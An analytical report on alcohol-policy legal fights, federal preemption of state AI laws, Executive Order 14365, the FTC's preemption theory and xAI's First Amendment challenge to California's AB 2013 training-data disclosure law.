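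If the estimate of 156 deaths a year is right, the five-year delay led to about 780 deaths, with a range of roughly 350 to 1,200. This assumes that the policy would have worked equally well in the earlier years.

In April 2024, shortly before the sunset clause would have ended the policy, parliament voted to keep it and raise the minimum to 65 pence, starting on 30 September. Most of the increase made up for inflation since 2018.

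### Four weeks of cancer warnings in Yukon

Yukon had been putting small labels about drinking during pregnancy on bottles since 1991. In 2017 its government-run liquor corporation agreed to test larger, brightly coloured ones in the only government liquor store in Whitehorse, the capital, a city of about 28,000 people. *Testing the Effectiveness of Enhanced Alcohol Warning Labels* (Vallance, Stockwell and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan to rotate three labels over eight months. One stated that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancers, another gave Canada's guidelines for low-risk drinking, and the third showed how many standard drinks were in the container. Yellowknife, in the neighbouring Northwest Territories, would keep its old labels for comparison.

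Staff began applying the labels on 20 November 2017. National industry groups immediately questioned the territory's authority to attach them and complained of trademark infringement and defamation. The corporation stopped on 19 December, after applying about 47,000 cancer labels. The government let the study resume in 2018 on condition that the cancer label was permanently dropped. The other two labels went on bottles from April until the end of July.

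No company sued, so no court ruled on the complaints. Stockwell, Solomon and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Cancer warning labels on alcohol containers* that the complaints had no legal merit. Several of these researchers had run the Yukon study and were hardly neutral, but the complaints do look weak, because Yukon had been labelling bottles for 26 years and the World Health Organization had classified alcohol as a carcinogen decades earlier.

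A government can have a strong case and still be unable to afford to defend it. In Yukon, as in New Zealand, the evidence of regulatory chill comes from the officials themselves. *Study was halted over YG's fear of litigation* (Plonka, 2020) reports that John Streicker, the minister responsible, worried about years of litigation that Yukon couldn't afford. In a statement quoted in Movendi International's *Canada*, the liquor corporation similarly said that it preferred to spend its money on social responsibility programmes.

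The interruption also damaged the evidence. *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2020) compared Whitehorse's alcohol sales with sales in the rest of Yukon and the Northwest Territories, and estimated that sales per person fell by 6.3% during the labelling period. Sales of the few products without the new labels rose by 6.9%, which is consistent with the labels putting buyers off.

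The timing is harder to explain. The estimated fall in sales was only 2.3% in the first two months, when staff were applying the cancer label. It reached 11.4% when they were applying only the other two labels, and 11.9% after the trial had ended. The effect may have built up gradually, perhaps helped by newspaper coverage of the dispute across Canada. But something else may have reduced sales in Whitehorse, such as a change in tourism, which the researchers could not measure directly. The study therefore can't show what the cancer warning did on its own, which a government defending such a warning in court would badly want to know.

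The industry's objections also gave the warning a lot of publicity. *Testing Alcohol Labels as a Tool to Communicate Cancer Risk to Drinkers* reports that awareness of the cancer risk rose even in Yellowknife, where no bottle carried the label, and suggests that news coverage of the dispute was the likely reason.

### Ireland's postponed labels

Ireland went further than Yukon by making cancer warnings a legal requirement. Regulations signed in May 2023 would have required every alcohol container to warn of cancer and liver disease from May 2026. Italy, France, Spain and other wine-producing countries objected through EU and World Trade Organization procedures. In July 2025 the Irish government postponed the requirement to September 2028, citing uncertainty about world trade while the United States was raising tariffs, so it is hard to tell how much the legal objections contributed.

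Some producers had already started printing the warnings. *Irish consumers influenced to buy less or no alcohol* (McCarthaigh, 2026) reports a study in which 25% of shoppers who noticed the warnings said they had bought less alcohol or none on that trip. This is weaker evidence than sales data, because people may misjudge what influenced them and those who notice a warning may already be worried about their drinking.

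In November 2026 the warnings were still not compulsory. Vinetur's *Alcohol Action Ireland says industry report seeks to derail Irish warning labels* (2026) reports that the campaign group accused the industry of trying to move the dispute to Brussels, which the group said could freeze the law.

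## Preemption from cigarettes and soda taxes to AI

An industry that keeps losing to cities or states can ask a higher level of government to override them. Cigarette companies got Congress to shield them from state rules in the 1960s, and soft-drink companies got California to shield them from city taxes in 2018. Since 2025, the White House and several AI companies have wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, and President Trump has meanwhile tried to restrain the states through an executive order.

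### Floors and ceilings

A higher government's law can set a floor, which lower governments may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. Federal nutrition labelling rules for packaged food are a ceiling, because a state can't require a different label.

Express preemption requires a clause in the federal statute. Without one, a court can still find implied preemption if federal rules occupy the whole field, if nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or if the state law is an obstacle to Congress's purpose. The obstacle theory is the easiest to apply broadly, because it depends on how a judge describes that purpose.

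Companies usually prefer to rely on an express preemption clause because they then need only a persuasive reading of the clause, not evidence about trade secrets or a theory of free speech.

### The cigarette ceiling

In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, ordered cigarette companies to warn on packs and in advertisements that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer. Congress replaced that order with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. Packs now had to carry only the warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In return, the act barred state and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, for about four years, any warning in advertisements.

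A second act, titled 1969 but passed in 1970, strengthened the warning and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also expanded federal preemption by barring states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes.

Massachusetts lost a case over that phrase three decades later. In 1999 the state's attorney general banned outdoor tobacco advertisements within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and required shops in the same areas to place indoor advertisements at least five feet above the floor. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the state argued that its rules regulated the location of advertisements, not their content. Justice O'Connor, writing for five of the nine justices, answered that a concern about children seeing cigarette advertisements was a concern about smoking and health,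 and that the 1969 text did not distinguish between location and content. The four dissenters thought Congress had wanted to spare companies 50 different warning texts, a problem that a rule about billboards near schools does not create. The Court's free-speech ruling in the same case applied only to cigars and smokeless tobacco, which the 1969 clause did not cover.

Congress sided partly with the dissenters in 2009, when it let states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising but not its content. Because of that limit, a federal appeals court held in 2012 that federal law preempted a New York City Board of Health order requiring shops to post graphic warnings beside their cigarette displays. Cigarette companies were blocking the FDA's own graphic warnings in court at the time, and still are, so preemption has kept cities and states from filling the gap left by that litigation.

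### State laws against city rules

Tobacco companies used state legislatures in the same way. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, said in 1995 that the companies could not win in city councils. They tried to move decisions to the state level, where health groups could not match their lobbyists. A typical bill combined modest statewide limits on smoking with a clause barring cities from going further, so legislators could present it as a health measure. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 19 states blocked local smoking rules for workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2004. Five years later only 12 did, so preemption can be removed, though often only after years of campaigning.

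By 2018, four California cities had taxed sugary drinks. Drinks companies spent millions of dollars supporting a ballot measure that would have required a two-thirds vote for any new local tax, including taxes that paid for police and libraries. Legislators who supported soda taxes thought the measure might pass and cripple city budgets. On 28 June 2018, the last day the sponsors could withdraw the measure, the state banned new local soda taxes until 2031, and the sponsors withdrew it.

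California's constitution gives cities with their own charters some power over local taxes, so one of them might have defeated the ban in court. The legislature therefore added a penalty that would take away a charter city's local sales-tax revenue if it passed a soda tax and won in court. In *Cultiva La Salud v. State of California* (2023), an appeals court struck down the penalty because it punished cities for using a power the constitution gave them, but the court left the ban in place. Santa Cruz, which had been preparing a soda tax in 2018, passed one in November 2024.

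The penalty was legally weak, but for almost five years it made testing the ban very risky for a city. It was designed to discourage cities from regulating, an effect known as regulatory chill. The federal government's later threat to withhold money from states with AI laws works in a similar way.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025, House leaders put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). The Senate's version tied the ban to broadband funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise had collapsed. But the ban was unusually hard to defend. Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who works on catastrophic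 AI risks, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced the state laws "with essentially nothing".

After a second attempt failed in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declares a policy of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and gives federal agencies several tasks:

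| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in late June |
| The Commerce Department makes states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | No notice by late June, and funding guidance still delayed in late September |
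| The FTC explains when its own statute preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposal in July |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national AI disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Clock starts only when the list appears |

The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, makes challenging state AI laws the Task Force's "sole responsibility". The Task Force can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

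The Commerce Department has been much slower. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the delays were raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through, and the Washington Legal Foundation found that the list and the funding notice were still missing in June. The threatened money is what remains of a $42 billion programme to extend broadband after states have paid for construction. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that senators from both parties were still asking how states could use that money.

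### Why the order cannot displace a state law

The US Constitution places itself, the statutes Congress passes under it, and treaties above state law. A federal regulation can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. An executive order instructs federal officials. Trump can order the Justice Department to sue, but the order gives the department no new law to sue under. Presidents have occasionally displaced state law through agreements with foreign governments, but this order does not rest on one.

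The order's drafters seem to have understood this, because they also told officials to recommend a preemption statute to Congress. A week after Trump signed the order, the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a campaign group, takes the same view.

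The funding threat has a similar limit. Congress sets the conditions on federal money for states, and an agency can't add one that the statute doesn't allow. The order applies the broadband penalty only to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also tells agencies to consider offering other grants only to states that promise not to enforce the AI laws in question. A state that needs the money may still agree to such a deal before a court decides whether it is lawful, just as California's cities complied under threat of an invalid penalty.

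#### The FTC's theory

The FTC's proposal of July 2026 is the administration's most developed attempt to use an existing statute to preempt state AI laws. The commission reasons that AI companies have led users to expect systems that aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal violates the FTC Act by deceiving them. If obeying a state law required such deception, the Act would preempt that law. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's AI Act appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's "ideological objectives".

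The commission's own proposal leaves a gap in the theory. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains that a company can avoid liability by prominently telling users what its model aims to do. A developer could then obey both laws by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado's law and disclosing the adjustment. The FTC might still use the obstacle theory to argue that state laws make hidden distortion more likely because companies will struggle to disclose every change.

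Even in final form, a policy statement would only announce how the FTC reads its statute. A judge would decide whether the statute preempts anything, and after *Loper Bright* would owe that reading no deference. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court had already given no weight to the FDA's declaration, in the preamble to a rule on drug labels, that federal law displaced many state lawsuits over inadequate warnings.

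The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) told the FTC that the agency lacks authority to preempt state laws and had not shown how obeying one deceives anybody. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, found doubts even among supporters of preemption. A federal agency that punishes a company for the ideological slant of its model's answers may itself violate the First Amendment. The FTC's deception theory also has little to do with the frontier safety laws, which require developers to publish documents and report incidents but do not regulate how a model answers.

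The FCC's authority looks no stronger. Even before the order, the agency had asked for comments on whether state AI laws hold back communications networks. Regulatory Oversight quotes FCC commissioner Anna Gomez calling the agency's power to preempt those laws "dubious at best".

#### Whether states held back

The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, some of them from Republicans (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026). Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill almost unanimously, with an audit requirement that goes beyond the California and New York laws. This is decent evidence that the order didn't discourage state AI legislation in general. It doesn't rule out an effect on particular kinds of bills, because the same article describes legislators retreating from broad rules on AI bias,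 the kind of law that the order attacked by name. Governors had been vetoing or stalling such bills before the order, so it probably explains only part of the retreat.

### Federal duties in exchange for a ceiling

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states some authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the first detailed bipartisan proposal on 4 June.

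Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, combined preemption of state laws with duties for AI developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Bullock adds that the draft would give a federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors.

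In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said this would displace California's training-data law and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. States could still enforce laws about how people use or deploy AI.

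The cigarette cases show how much could depend on the words "specifically regulating". Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does in practice, regardless of its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. Similarly, a state law on how chatbots treat children might look like a rule about deployment, but a court might consider it a rule about development if developers could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted parts of a Texas law against building systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

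The sponsors answered some of this criticism when they introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal duties cover and left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

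By mid-September, the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block dangerous models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

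### The argument for one standard

A developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so it can't easily make a separate version for each state. The strictest large state can therefore set the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say in its legislature. S&P Global reports that two Republican members of Congress called New York a "de facto national regulator" for this reason. It also cites a count showing that states enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Large companies can pay lawyers to keep track of these laws, but a start-up may not be able to. A letter to the Commerce Department from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans and other lawmakers adds that general consumer laws already cover many of the risks.

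For the most dangerous models, the better argument for federal regulation is that the federal government is more competent to do it. It has intelligence agencies, technical staff and decades of experience writing complicated rules. Bullock gives the example of the Illinois audit requirement, under which AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors. The statute sets only vague standards and gives no state agency explicit power to write better ones. Auditors may then compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and withdraw licences. California's law has a similar weakness, since a safety framework that Bullock calls "barebones" is enough for xAI to comply.

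A single federal law would also remove some grounds for industry lawsuits. Nobody could claim that federal law preempts it or that it intrudes on interstate commerce, which Congress has the power to regulate. Companies could still bring First Amendment and trade-secret claims.

These are good reasons for federal duties but weaker reasons for a ceiling, at least on catastrophic risk. The transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, according to Bullock, so the burden of complying with all three should currently be modest. The worry about a patchwork is more convincing for the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and privacy, which the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave in place.

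A ceiling without federal duties would leave developers with no specific safety rules, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that even the June draft takes the floor that state laws now provide and "turns it into a federal ceiling". He worries that states could not respond to new dangers while Congress stalls. A three-year limit reduces that problem, but three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could extend the limit.

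Courts can also block federal duties after preemption has taken effect, as happened with cigarette warnings. Congress could guard against this by preempting state law only while the federal duties are in force. If a judge suspended the duty to publish a safety framework, for example, the state versions would apply again until the case ended. Developers would then have less to gain from challenging the federal law.

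### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, so a bare moratorium on state AI laws now looks very unlikely. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats can't on their own impose federal duties and leave the states free to add more. The most plausible bill trades federal duties for preemption, and the scope of that preemption will be the main thing to negotiate.

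Democrats disagree on the terms. Trahan helped write the House bill, while a Democratic House commission on AI said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

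## California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 makes AI developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Congress has not passed a law overriding it, so xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has had to challenge it under the Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The court's reasoning could affect many other laws that require AI companies to publish information.

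### What developers have to publish

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Before offering a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, a developer must post a summary of the system's training data on its website. The duty also covers systems released since January 2022, and it applies again whenever an update, such as retraining, materially changes how a system works or performs.

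Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 topics that a summary must cover. They include:

- where the datasets came from or who owns them, and how they serve the system's purpose
- what kinds of data they contain, and roughly how many data points
- whether they include copyrighted or otherwise protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
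- whether they include personal information
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems offered only to the federal government. It has no exemption for small developers, for models whose weights anyone can download, or for trade secrets. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices.

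AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" but does not specify how detailed it must be. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and lists broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. xAI's summary also names broad groups of sources. An illustrator could not tell from it whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing, though it might at most suggest where to start looking.

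### xAI's three claims

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect and 15 months after California enacted it.

xAI's main claim is that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, in violation of the First Amendment. It also accuses the state of viewpoint discrimination, which would justify strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* treats the First Amendment claim as the one with the widest consequences, because a broad ruling for xAI could threaten almost any disclosure law.

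The company also claims the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. It says it chooses its datasets to give its models an advantage and works hard to keep them secret. In its complaint, quoted by Simpson, xAI calls AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Cigarette companies made a similar argument when Massachusetts wanted to publish their ingredients, but a full ingredient list reveals much more to a rival than a list of broad data sources does. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source, such as an archive no competitor has thought of licensing, but much less plausible for "public internet data".

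Finally, xAI claims that the law is too vague. The 12 topics are open-ended, and a developer that describes its data too briefly could face an enforcement action without having known how much detail the law required.

xAI's vagueness and trade-secret claims are hard to argue together. To prove a taking, xAI has to show that the law requires it to disclose details of real value to its rivals, while also arguing that nobody can tell what the law requires. A company may plead both and see which one succeeds. California defends the law by saying that general descriptions are enough, but the more general they are, the less they help anyone compare models, which is supposed to be the law's justification.

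### Judge Bernal's order

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI was entitled to sue but had not shown that any of its three claims was likely to succeed, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law.

#### Speech

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that under Ninth Circuit precedent, a law requiring public disclosure faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought the training-data summaries were probably commercial because they help people compare the AI models on the market, and so relate to an "actual or potential" transaction. This is a fairly broad view of commercial speech, since a developer posts the summary on a website and many readers will never buy anything.

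xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias in training data. It pointed to the Senate Floor Analysis, a document that staff prepare for senators before a vote. Bernal noted that the passage about bias came from a supporter's testimony. No legislator had said it, and the statute neither asks developers about bias nor tries to steer what their models produce. xAI would have had a much better argument if the same words had appeared in the bill's findings or in a speech by its author.

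Bias has come up again on appeal, where California argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases and limitations might come from. Helping users notice a bias is different from pressing a company to remove it, but xAI can now quote the state itself on the subject, which is more useful than quoting a witness.

After deciding that the speech was commercial, Bernal had to choose between the lenient *Zauderer* test and the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He suggested that he might accept the summaries as purely factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. But he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising, and he considered this case "even further afield" from it. Another judge could reasonably have disagreed, because the Ninth Circuit had accepted in the San Francisco soda case that *Zauderer* also covers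 health warnings.

Bernal thought it was too early to say whether AB 2013 was more extensive than *Central Hudson* allows. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as concluding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". That was not enough for a preliminary injunction, which requires a probable win.

This part of the order looks most vulnerable on appeal. Under *Central Hudson* the government must justify the law, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whoever has the burden of proof at trial also has it at the injunction stage. So if the evidence did not yet show whether the law went too far, xAI can argue that the uncertainty should have counted against California. California's best answer is probably that a high-level summary burdens xAI so little that the state had little to justify.

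#### Trade secrets

The trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The company could have strengthened its claim by identifying a particular dataset, showing that its rivals do not know about it, and explaining why even a general summary would reveal it. Courts let companies file such evidence under seal, so xAI could have given the judge those details without disclosing them to competitors.

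xAI can try again with better evidence, because Bernal did not rule that training data can never be a trade secret. Its strongest evidence would probably concern data it had collected before September 2024. Under the Supreme Court's *Monsanto* decision, a takings claim depends heavily on what the owner could reasonably expect, and until then xAI had no AB 2013 to plan around.

### The appeal

Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules. The law remains in force, so the suit has not delayed xAI's duty to comply.

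xAI wants the appeals court to apply strict scrutiny. California describes the summaries as factual information about a product and wants a much more lenient test. The state also says that xAI still hasn't identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting California. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had almost 30 co-signatories, including industry groups, child safety organizations and First Amendment scholars. LASST's senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean towards California, but worried that repeated injunction motions would cause AI laws to go in and out of effect unpredictably.

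The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also sided with the state. It argued in its brief that people need accurate information about AI systems to make decisions as consumers and citizens, so courts should be lenient when they review laws that provide it. The institute added that AB 2013 did not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech. Its support shows that the First Amendment argument has two sides, because compelled disclosure restricts a company's choice about what to say but gives everyone else more information.

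At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question concerned the main weakness in the state's position, because almost any fact about a company might interest some consumer. If an interest in informing people were enough, California could make xAI publish its internal emails. The state needs a limit, and the Ninth Circuit's earlier cases suggest a few.

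### Reporting facts and judging risks

The court has ruled on several other disclosure laws since 2019. Most of the rulings in this table concerned preliminary injunctions, so "allowed" does not always mean that the law survived a final ruling.

| Law and case | What companies had to disclose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's phone notice, *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) | That carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines | *Zauderer* | Allowed |
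| California's social media law, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | How they moderate content in categories such as hate speech and misinformation | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| California's children's online safety law, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | The risks their services pose to children, and how they reduce them | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Oregon's drug-price law, *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) | Costs, profits and reasons for large price increases | *Central Hudson* | Allowed |
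| California's climate laws, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | Emissions from their own operations and purchased energy | *Central Hudson* | Allowed |
| The same | Indirect emissions from suppliers, customers and others | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| The same | Financial risks from climate change | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |

In *X Corp.*, the judges suggested that a state could require a social media company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. California had gone further by making companies report on politically charged categories that the state had chosen. The problem in *NetChoice* was that businesses had to "opine on" the risk of children seeing harmful content. Berkeley's notice survived partly because it did not make phone shops take sides in a heated political controversy.

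Scientific disagreement about a danger can be enough for courts to strike down a compulsory warning, though. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the circuit's courts have also struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, for this reason. A compulsory warning about a disputed AI risk would face the same objection.

#### Drug prices in Oregon

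In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), two judges disagreed about where factual disclosure ends. Oregon requires drug companies to report on any drug that costs at least $100 a month and has risen in price by 10% or more in a year. Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, treated the whole report as commercial speech because it gives economic information about products on sale. Judge Carlos Bea agreed that Oregon could demand figures such as prices and sales revenue, but he thought that requiring a company to explain its pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech and failed strict scrutiny.

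The majority's view helps California, because AB 2013 also requires some explanations, such as why a developer cleaned its data. PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' association, has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

Both judges rejected the association's claim that Oregon was taking trade secrets. The state normally publishes the reports, but withholds anything that qualifies as a trade secret unless the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023 companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had not published any of them. Bea reasoned that Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. xAI can argue that AB 2013 is harsher because it gives developers no way to withhold a secret. California can answer that AB 2013 requires only a summary, whereas Oregon required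 detailed costs and profits.

#### Emissions and climate risk

The most important recent precedent is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided on 9 November 2026, nine days before the xAI hearing. Business groups had challenged two California laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The court estimated that the first law covers about 1,971 companies and the second about 2,675 (Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026).

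Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote for the majority, accepted that the state could require a company to report its own emissions and those from the energy it buys. These figures are facts about the company's operations that may matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets". California also had evidence from studies that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

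The state had also justified the requirement by saying that some companies were misleading the public about their environmental record. The court found too little evidence of this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The state's other two interests, informing investors and reducing emissions, were enough to uphold the requirement. Nguyen did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because this part of SB 253 passed the harder test anyway. Koh had avoided the question in the same way, and the judges in the xAI case could too.

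The court treated indirect emissions differently, even though they are also numbers, because they come from other businesses. A company would have to collect the figures from its suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages. The judges doubted that either method would be accurate enough, and thought the figures were too weakly connected to investors' decisions for reporting them to count as commercial speech. California had no evidence that reporting indirect emissions would reduce them.

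SB 261 failed because the court saw it as forcing companies to express subjective judgments on a politically contested subject. The law would have required them to assess possible future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to consider how climate change should influence their strategy.

That distinction is not clean, because federal securities law already makes public companies describe their main business risks to investors, which also requires predictions. The court also said that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly. A limit on emissions would usually cost a company far more than a report, but strict scrutiny requires the option that restricts speech least, and a direct limit restricts no speech. A legislature that chooses transparency as the gentler way to regulate AI may therefore find it harder to defend than a rule about what developers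 do.

After the ruling, a district judge must decide whether SB 253's requirement on indirect emissions is severable from the rest of the law. If it isn't, California could also lose the reports on direct emissions, even though the first were due on 10 November. Oregon faced a similar problem in the drug-price case. The trial judge had examined only the duty to explain price increases, but struck down the whole reporting requirement because the state had raised severability too late. The requirement survived because Oregon won its appeal.

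#### Where AB 2013 falls

The climate ruling binds the judges in the xAI case unless a larger Ninth Circuit panel rehears the climate case. Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires look closer to the emissions figures the court allowed than to the risk reports it blocked. They are facts about a developer's past work on a product that people can use, such as when it collected its data, how much it used and whether it bought any.

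Some of the 12 topics are harder to defend. A developer that has copied billions of web pages may not know which contain protected material, and finding out could require legal opinions about other people's work. xAI could compare this to estimating a supplier's emissions. The link to a purchase also differs, because the climate ruling relied on the needs of investors, while California relies on the needs of people choosing an AI model. The state will need to show that training data affects that choice. A court might block one or two topics and leave the others in force if California persuades it that they can stand alone.

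Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend that legislators ask for facts about a product and avoid questions that make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. This is sensible legal advice, but it limits what the public can learn about danger. CAIDP argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data, so a summary might mention such filtering, but it would not show whether the filtering worked. Asking a developer how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon would be more informative, but it would require a prediction about risk, which is much closer to what the Ninth Circuit blocked in SB 261.

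## Colorado's AI Act and Minnesota's nudification ban

xAI sued two more states in 2026. Colorado agreed within three weeks not to enforce its AI Act against the company, and legislators replaced the Act in May. Minnesota fought the suit over its ban on "nudification" tools and kept the ban in force for two months, until a federal appeals court suspended it on 2 October. No court has decided whether either law is constitutional.

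### What Colorado's first Act required

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. It put duties on developers, which build the systems, and on deployers, which use them, such as employers and banks.

Developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. They had to tell deployers how they had tested for it, publish a summary of how they managed the risk, and notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably discriminated. Jenner & Block explain that deployers had to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and tell people when a system was involved in a decision about them. Each violation could cost $20,000.

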